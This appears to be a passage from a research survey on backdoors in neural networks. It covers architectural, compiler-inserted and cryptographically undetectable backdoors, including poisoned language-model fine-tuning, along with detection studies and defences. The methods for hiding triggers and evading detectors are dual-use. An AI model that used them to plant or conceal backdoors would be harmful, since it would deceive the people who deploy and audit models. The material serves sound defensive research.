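Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with one learned from poisoned data, using the BadNets method, and with Hong and colleagues' hand-edited backdoor. For the accuracy figures, they trained 50 CIFAR-10 networks with each attack and kept the best. In a separate test, they took networks trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. They also discarded all the weights of backdoored networks and trained the same architectures from scratch on new data.

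| Backdoor | Accuracy without / with trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% / 77.8% | – | – |
| Learned | 81.2% / 10.1% | Faded slowly | Gone |
| Hand-edited | 77.0% / 19.6% | Gone after one pass | Gone |
| Architectural | 80.2% / 10.0% | Still worked | Still worked |

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor stored only in the weights, because it replaces all of them. The architectural backdoor survived retraining, even when the new task was recognising 12 celebrities. The trigger reduced accuracy to random guessing, and the network identified everyone in the examples shown as Will Smith.

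Langford and colleagues argue that no amount of training can remove some of these backdoors. Suppose the network multiplies all its outputs by (1 − d), where d is 1 when the trigger is present. Every output for a triggered image is then zero, whatever the weights are. The gradients are multiplied by the same zero, so training on triggered images cannot change the weights, even if the defender knows the trigger and labels the images correctly.

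The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) is too broad in describing architectural backdoors as immune to cleaning the data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning alone. Tang and colleagues' module recognises its triggers with trained weights, so resetting all the weights would erase that ability. Briglia and colleagues' trigger detector has no trainable weights and would survive, but it adds a list of numbers calculated from the original model's activations. Those numbers would probably no longer produce the intended behaviour in a model retrained from scratch.

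Training can still help if the defender also changes the network's structure. Langford and colleagues added a trainable layer before the network and another after it. The first layer alters the pixel values, so the attacker's trigger no longer matches the pattern that sets off the detector. This disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The backdoor is still in the network, but the attacker no longer knows which input activates it.

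### Inspecting the graph

A network with a learned or hand-edited backdoor can have the same graph as a clean one, in which case a defender can't find the backdoor by inspecting the graph. An architectural backdoor has to add or change an operation, and each operation has a fixed meaning that a person or program can read. The defender can also compare the graph with the published design, which is often easier to obtain than a trusted copy of the weights. But differences are not always suspicious, since even popular versions of ResNet18 differ from the original design, as Langford and colleagues point out.

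For an architectural backdoor to survive retraining, the part that detects the trigger must read something the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights. In most networks, that means the raw input, the final output or the output of layers that the user keeps frozen. A defender can therefore concentrate on the few operations that use these values.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose a simpler rule of rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output. This rule would catch their own backdoor and probably Tang and colleagues' module. It would miss a backdoor that Langford and colleagues added to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, because that backdoor's detector takes only the network's own output scores as input.

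Banning particular formulas would not work either, because an attacker has many alternatives. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate using only four standard operations, and an attacker can construct any other logic gate from NAND gates. Drawing the graph has limits too. The common tool torchviz shows only components with trainable weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. Part of YOLOv5, an ordinary object detector, also looks much like a backdoor when drawn.

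### How often developers notice

Langford and colleagues tested whether 11 students with machine-learning experience, including five PhD candidates, could spot the extra code. The participants first chose between pairs of architectures after reading each for a minute, without knowing that some had backdoors. The researchers then explained what an architectural backdoor is and gave them two minutes per architecture to find anything suspicious.

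Briglia and colleagues later ran a similar study with 14 practitioners, most of them PhD students. Each reviewed a clean and a backdoored version of two model files, with 15 minutes before the warning and five minutes after it.

| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the backdoored code, before the warning | 12 of 36 | 18 of 28 |
| Backdoors identified, after the warning | 11 of 30 | 1 of 28 |

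The preferences in Langford and colleagues' study are hard to interpret because each pair contained two different architectures, such as AlexNet and ResNet. Participants often chose the one they knew better or the one with simpler-looking code. Briglia and colleagues compared two versions of the same model, so their result shows more clearly that the extra code did not deter participants. None of them raised a security concern before the warning.

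After the warning, participants in the earlier study found 37% of the backdoors. (The results for each network add up to 11 successes, although the paper prints the total as 10.) Eight of the 11 successes came from two networks, and the other three came from 19 reviews of the remaining four. Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean networks, so a reviewer's suspicion was weak evidence of a backdoor. They most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights.

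The lower detection rate in the newer study may be due to longer files and less time per file. The backdoor made up only 1% to 1.5% of the code. But the researchers had picked out the right files, and a real reviewer would first have to find them in a whole software package. Both studies are too small to estimate how well developers in general would do.

Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored architectures to two language models in January 2024. Google's Bard identified three of the six backdoors when asked whether anything looked suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 flagged only one, in which the attacker had replaced the letter "x" with lookalikes from other alphabets, and described it as a possible typing error. Bard also often flagged harmless components, and the test included no clean architectures for measuring false alarms. Both models are long out of date, and a test of current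 models, such as those Zeng and colleagues used to audit weights, could give a very different result.

### Backdoors added after training

Before deploying a network, developers often export its graph to a standard file format. A compiler then turns the graph into a program for particular hardware. Someone who controls either step can add a backdoor after the defender has checked the training data, the code and the weights.

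*ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors hidden as extra logic in model files in ONNX, a common export format. It notes that the documentation for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs these files, describes no built-in way to verify or sign a graph. A signature would help a defender detect changes made after the file was signed, but not a backdoor that was already in it.

In *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a malicious compiler adds the backdoor as extra instructions that exist only in the compiled program. The original weights are clean, so checking them cannot reveal the backdoor. Ordinary testing is also very unlikely to activate it, because its image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, or about 10⁹⁰ possibilities.

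The text trigger is a particular pattern of repeated words, such as the spacing between several uses of "and". The pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, but it has only 22 bits of entropy, which means there are about four million possible triggers. A defender who knew the style of trigger and could test 1,000 texts a second would need at most about 70 minutes to try them all.

A compiler that hasn't been tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Compilers often reorder calculations for speed, and because computers round the result of each step, reordering can slightly change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neuron with a threshold between these two values could be inactive before compilation and active afterward.

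*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that exploits such tiny differences. The attacker prepares the original model. In tests on six models and three compilers, the models behaved like clean ones before compilation, so a defender testing them at that stage would see no misbehaviour, but after compilation the trigger worked every time. The paper also reports natural triggers in 31 of 100 real-world models, so compilation can change a model's answers even without an attacker.

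Defenders therefore need to check the version of the model that will run. Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the graph after the compiler has optimised it, although the optimised graph is harder to read. Trigger reconstruction is also harder at this stage, because a compiled program usually provides no gradients.

### Newer automatic checks

A program can prove that a graph is safe from one kind of harm. Servers often process requests from several users together in a batch, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents backdoors that let an attacker read or replace another user's output. It also presents a checker that analyses how information flows through the graph and can prove, without needing the trigger, that no user's input can affect another user's result.

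Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from Hugging Face, a large public collection, and found over 200 that accidentally leaked information between users. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which chooses how to round numbers based on the values it is processing. However, the checker would not detect a backdoor that changes only the attacker's own result, and the proof assumes that the compiler can be trusted.

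Briglia and colleagues instead monitor the model while it runs. Their detector measures how similar the activations in each layer are to those in the next, and learns the normal pattern from clean requests. Their backdoor adds numbers that disturb this pattern. On one model, the detector flagged all 500 triggered requests and 2.6% of clean ones. On a second model, it flagged 92.4% of triggered requests and 9.9% of clean ones.

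These rates are per request, not per model. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, the first detector would raise about 260 false alarms for each real one. It also cannot find the backdoor before someone uses the trigger. But once it flags a request, the defender can look for the word that caused the alarm. In the first model, this search ranked the true trigger first in 499 of 500 cases. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change over several layers, but they did not test this.

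## What has been proved about hiding and recovering backdoors

A proof can show that no efficient detector will catch a backdoor, whereas an experiment can show only that the detectors it tested miss it, and a better one may catch it later. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most such proofs assume, as encryption does, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

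*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind for backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues later offered one for trained image classifiers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a result that favours the defender when the backdoor comes from poisoned labels.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the proof shows |
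|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished network | Answers to queries | No efficient defender can tell that there is a backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | All the weights and the training data | No efficient defender can tell that there is a backdoor |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of a trained classifier | All the weights | No efficient defender can reliably tell the network from a harmless noisy copy |
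| Kaneko | The labels of the training examples | The weights, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can recover the trigger rule |

### A trigger that only the attacker can sign

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues add the checking procedure to a classifier as an extra circuit. The circuit treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and leaves the answer unchanged otherwise.

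A digit image of 28 × 28 pixels has room for such a signature. An attacker could store a 512-bit signature in the lowest bit of 512 pixels, which changes each pixel by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker would compute the signature from the rest of the image, so every image would have its own trigger.

A defender who can only query the network would have to find an input on which its output differs from the clean network's, and any such input contains a valid signature. Reconstructing a trigger from queries is therefore as hard as forging a signature. Seeing the attacker's triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, unlike seeing a BadNets patch, which anyone can copy.

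A defender who reads the network may recognise the circuit as a signature checker, just as they might recognise an architectural backdoor, because the proof does not guarantee that the circuit is hidden. They still could not activate the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent. The attacker converts it into a network of similar size that behaves identically but has enough redundancy that changing any single weight affects no output. All the gradients are therefore zero, so fine-tuning never changes the weights. A defender would probably notice that fine-tuning had done nothing. The defender could also change many weights at once, which the proof does not cover.

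### A backdoor in the random numbers

The result for defenders who can see all the weights concerns random Fourier features, a way to train a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π · (g · x + b))

where x is the input and the weights g and the constant b are random. Each weight in g is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, I) for the whole list. Training never changes these numbers and fits only the weights that lead to the output.

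The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, the key, and draws each neuron's weights g so that g · key is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. They otherwise train the network honestly on the customer's data. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign.

For example, if g · x + b is 0.1 for a neuron, the neuron outputs cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If g · key is 3.5, its output for the triggered input is cos(7.2π), or −0.81. Every neuron's output changes sign in this way, so the final score does too, and the network switches from one of its two answers to the other.

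Someone who knew the key would see at once that the weights gather in evenly spaced bands along its direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, telling these weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Having the training data does not help the defender.

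But anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can copy the trigger by subtracting one input from the other to get the key. A customer can also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored networks and clean ones. But by default, they drew the weights with a method that only approximates the distribution in the proof. Failing to detect a backdoor also doesn't prove that detection is hard, so the case for undetectability still rests on the lattice assumption.

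A hidden backdoor may also give its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this network than the key provides. Their own construction gives the key's owner a provable advantage, and even a defender with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the weights from clean ones. But it needs a random first layer that training does not change, and the owner can only make two different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, not force an answer of their choice.

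### Hiding an edit under noise

The distribution of clean weights is known exactly for random features, but not for networks trained in the ordinary way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a 2026 paper on hiding backdoors in modern networks, names this as an obstacle to a full proof for its method. Choudhary and colleagues avoid the problem by constructing their own clean comparison.

They take a trained classifier and edit only the fully connected layers at its end. Suppose a neuron in one of these layers has the list of incoming weights w. The clean comparison and the backdoored network replace it with

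clean comparison: w + η

backdoored network: w + η + ξ · v

Here η is random noise with variance τ² in every entry, v is a secret direction of length 1, and ξ is a random strength that differs from neuron to neuron and has variance σ². The direction is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. The attacker designs a faint trigger that pushes the layer's input activations along v, and the added term passes this signal on towards the target class.

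Subtracting w and dividing by τ turns the two cases into

clean comparison: N(0, I)

backdoored network: N(0, I + θ · v vᵀ), with θ = σ² / τ²

The first distribution is a round cloud of points. The second is the same cloud stretched along v, where its variance is 1 + θ instead of 1. The detection problem of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is to decide which distribution a set of samples came from without knowing v.

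Suppose there are 400 samples with 10,000 entries each, v has 20 non-zero entries of equal size, and θ is 2. Someone who knows v could easily detect the difference, because the variance along v would measure about 3 instead of 1. Without knowing v, checking the entries one at a time would not pick out the 20 affected ones. Each has a variance of 1 + 2/20 = 1.1, but chance alone pushes the largest estimates among the other 9,980 to about 1.3. Testing every possible set of 20 entries would work, but there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ of them.

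The proof shows that an efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve sparse PCA. Someone could multiply a set of sparse PCA samples by τ, add them to the weights of a trained classifier and run the detector on the result. The result is exactly the clean comparison network if the samples came from the round cloud and exactly the backdoored network if they came from the stretched cloud, so the detector's output would identify the cloud.

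Researchers believe sparse PCA is hard because an efficient algorithm for it would also solve the planted clique problem, which involves detecting a small group of points that are all connected to each other in an otherwise random graph. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, a 2026 paper, notes that after decades of effort nobody has found an efficient algorithm for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the graph.

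### How far the proof covers the tested networks

Choudhary and colleagues tested three network designs on three datasets, with ten backdoored networks and ten noisy clean copies in each of the nine settings. Across three detectors, the mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12, about what guessing would produce with so few networks per setting. The table shows the total number of alarms over all nine settings.

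| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged, of 90 | Noisy clean copies flagged, of 90 | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless here. UNICORN flagged nearly twice as many backdoored networks as clean ones. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so UNICORN may have detected a weak signal.

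The theorem compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy of the original, not with an ordinary trained network. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass the harmless noisy copy and therefore cannot flag the backdoored network either. But the theorem doesn't rule out a policy of rejecting any network that seems to contain added noise. The operators of a public model collection could adopt this policy, and they would reject few harmless networks if honest developers rarely add noise.

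The argument also requires the noisy copy to behave like the original. In the proof, the two give the same answer wherever the original is confident enough. In the experiments, they agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the setting. The trigger worked about equally often on both, so the noise does not seem to have created a backdoor of its own.

The guarantee is also weaker than is usual in cryptography. It ensures that a detector's advantage is o(1), meaning that the advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but it doesn't specify how fast. An advantage of 1 / ln(d), where d is the width, would satisfy it and still be 0.16 at a width of 512 and 0.07 at a width of one million. Cryptographers usually require a negligible advantage, which shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of the size. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot provide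 this, partly because some algorithms for sparse PCA run faster than exponential time.

A more serious problem is that the tested networks are far from the conditions that the theorem describes. It requires θ to become small relative to

k · √(ln d / t)

where k is the number of non-zero entries in v and t is the number of edited neurons. For ResNet18, with k = 22, d = 512 and t = 10, this comes to about 17. The reported settings imply that θ was at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues consider this compatible with the theorem because θ / k does not grow systematically with width, but a statement about ever wider layers guarantees nothing for a layer of 512.

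At θ = 9,200, the secret term adds on average 18 times as much as the noise does to the squared length of a neuron's weight change. A defender who has the original weights should therefore find the edit easily, even though the proof is meant to cover such a defender too.

Accuracy could also reveal the edit. The noisy copies stayed within 0.24 percentage points of the originals, but the backdoored ResNet18 networks for house numbers averaged 85.2%, compared with 94.3% before the edit. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could identify many of them without examining the weights. The vision transformers were harder to detect this way because they lost at most 1.4 points. The low detection rates are thus evidence about three existing detectors, and the theorem does not guarantee similar rates for every other detector on networks of this size.

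Fine-tuning gave uneven results. Choudhary and colleagues trained the fully connected layers for 20 passes over a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
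| German traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The same small convolutional design kept its backdoor on CIFAR-10 but lost it almost completely on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the network regained most of its lost accuracy after a single pass, so a defender could not have taken that recovery as evidence that the backdoor was gone.

### Installing a rule through labels means learning it

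Blocking one trigger word does not help much if the attacker has a rule for making endless new triggers, so a defender needs the rule itself. The signature backdoor shows that an attacker who builds the check into the network can keep others from producing triggers. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could similarly protect a rule using only poisoned data.

In Kaneko's setting, the attacker may choose the kinds of input to train on and even run the training, but the rule affects the process only through the labels that mark which examples are triggers. The defender knows the training procedure and has examples of the same kind, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The proof has four steps.

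1. The attacker's training program takes a certain number of labelled examples and returns a network that usually misbehaves on triggers and rarely on other inputs.
2. That network is also a classifier for the rule, because anyone can give it an input and see whether it misbehaves. If it misses 4% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, the classifier is wrong 3% of the time.
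3. The program learns about the rule only from the labelled examples. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same program and get an equally accurate classifier.
4. So any rule that the attacker can install efficiently, the defender can recover efficiently. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

A secret key does not change this. If the network receives the key as part of its input, the defender can read it there. Otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the same proof applies.

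This result does not limit attackers with direct access. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who write cryptographic operations straight into a transformer's weights. Kaneko also discusses Christiano and colleagues, who let the attacker choose the backdoored function directly. They prove that efficient defence is possible for functions that can be learned efficiently but, under a strong cryptographic assumption, not for all functions that can be computed efficiently.

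### A learnable key and a hard one

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. With the learnable key, the attacker picked one secret position, and a list was a trigger if the number in that position was at least 512.

With the hard key, the attacker picked 16 secret multipliers. A list of numbers was a trigger if multiplying each number by its multiplier, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. With just two numbers and the multipliers 3 and 5, the list (200, 100) gives 1,100 and a remainder of 76, so it isn't a trigger. The list (200, 190) gives 1,550 and a remainder of 526, so it is a trigger. Because the remainder goes back to 0 whenever the sum reaches a multiple of 1,024, a small change to a list often changes whether it is a trigger, which gives gradient descent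 little guidance.

The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the same number of examples. The table shows the range of the four models' accuracy on new lists. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Trigger examples | Learnable key: attacker / defender | Hard key: attacker / defender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 / 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 / 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 / 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 / 0.49–0.51 |
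| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 / 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 / 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 / 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 / 0.48–0.51 |

With the learnable key, the attacker and the defender improved together, but both failed with the hard key. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly with the hard key, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the problem to be cryptographically hard, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails on this rule.

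Three published poisoning attacks on text gave similar results. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 and the defender's from 0.80 to 0.88.

### Where the labelled triggers come from

Kaneko's theorem covers recovering a rule from labelled triggers, but not detecting whether a network has a backdoor. A defender who has only a suspicious network has no labelled triggers. The recovered rule is a trained model that can classify an input but doesn't describe the rule in words or generate new triggers. A defender who already knows what the malicious output looks like could get the same classification by running the backdoored network on the input.

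Another experiment measured how hard it is to obtain the examples. To be a trigger, an input had to contain every string in a chosen set of one to ten. A defender with correct labels needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then had the defender find likely triggers with Piccolo, a trigger reconstruction method, and label them by running the backdoored model.

With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. Some runs with nine strings, and most with ten, failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the exact malicious output, which a defender who only suspects a backdoor would not have.

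The theorem also excludes some poisoning attacks, because it applies only when the attacker trains on the same kinds of input that later activate the backdoor. This rules out adaptive poisoning, in which the attacker trains on weakened triggers and uses the full trigger only later, to activate the backdoor. It also rules out attacks in which the attacker designs the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key.

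### What the proofs imply together

An attacker with direct access to a network, or to the random numbers used in training it, can hide a backdoor in ways that an attacker who only poisons labels cannot. In the signature backdoor, only the holder of the secret key can make triggers, however many examples the defender has seen. In the random-feature backdoor, even a defender who inspects all the weights cannot tell that anything is wrong. A backdoor learned from poisoned labels cannot be cryptographically protected against someone who has enough labelled examples.

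These results do not settle whether edited backdoors are usually harder to detect, because the proofs of undetectability cover only specially designed edits. DFBA's chain of single neurons, for example, is also a direct edit, but DFBScanner caught every network that contained one.

The proofs also do not show that defenders will usually find a learned backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that poisoning probably cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, because defences such as Spectral Signature can find poisoned data. Adaptive poisoning has since evaded Spectral Signature. Kaneko's theorem does not show that detection is likely, because a backdoor that is easy to learn from labelled triggers can still be hard to notice without them.

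### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are undetectable, a defender can still try to make them harmless without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this. When an attacker may have chosen an input, the method runs the network on random inputs instead and works out the answer for the original input from the results.

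Suppose the correct answer is a linear function, 100 + 3x, and an attacker has corrupted the network's answer at x = 50. The defender queries the network at x = 20 and x = 80 and gets 160 and 340. The straight line through these points gives the correct answer at x = 50, which is 250. If the network is wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of random pairs include a wrong answer, so the median result from many pairs will almost certainly be right.

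For inputs with many numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues draw two random points on a line through the input in question, so that each point alone is a typical input. The number of queries does not grow with the size of the input, and the defender needs no labelled data. But the method amplifies small errors, so for an input of 784 numbers, the basic guarantee requires most of the network's answers to be about 16,000 times as accurate as the answer the defender wants.

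They also prove versions for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The guarantees require that the correct answers come close to one of these forms and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. The network only has to be accurate on average, so the guarantees hold whether the attacker trained the backdoor, edited it into the weights or built it into the architecture. Recognising objects in photographs and writing text are not known to fit any of these forms, so the guarantees do not yet cover the networks for which backdoors are a practical concern.
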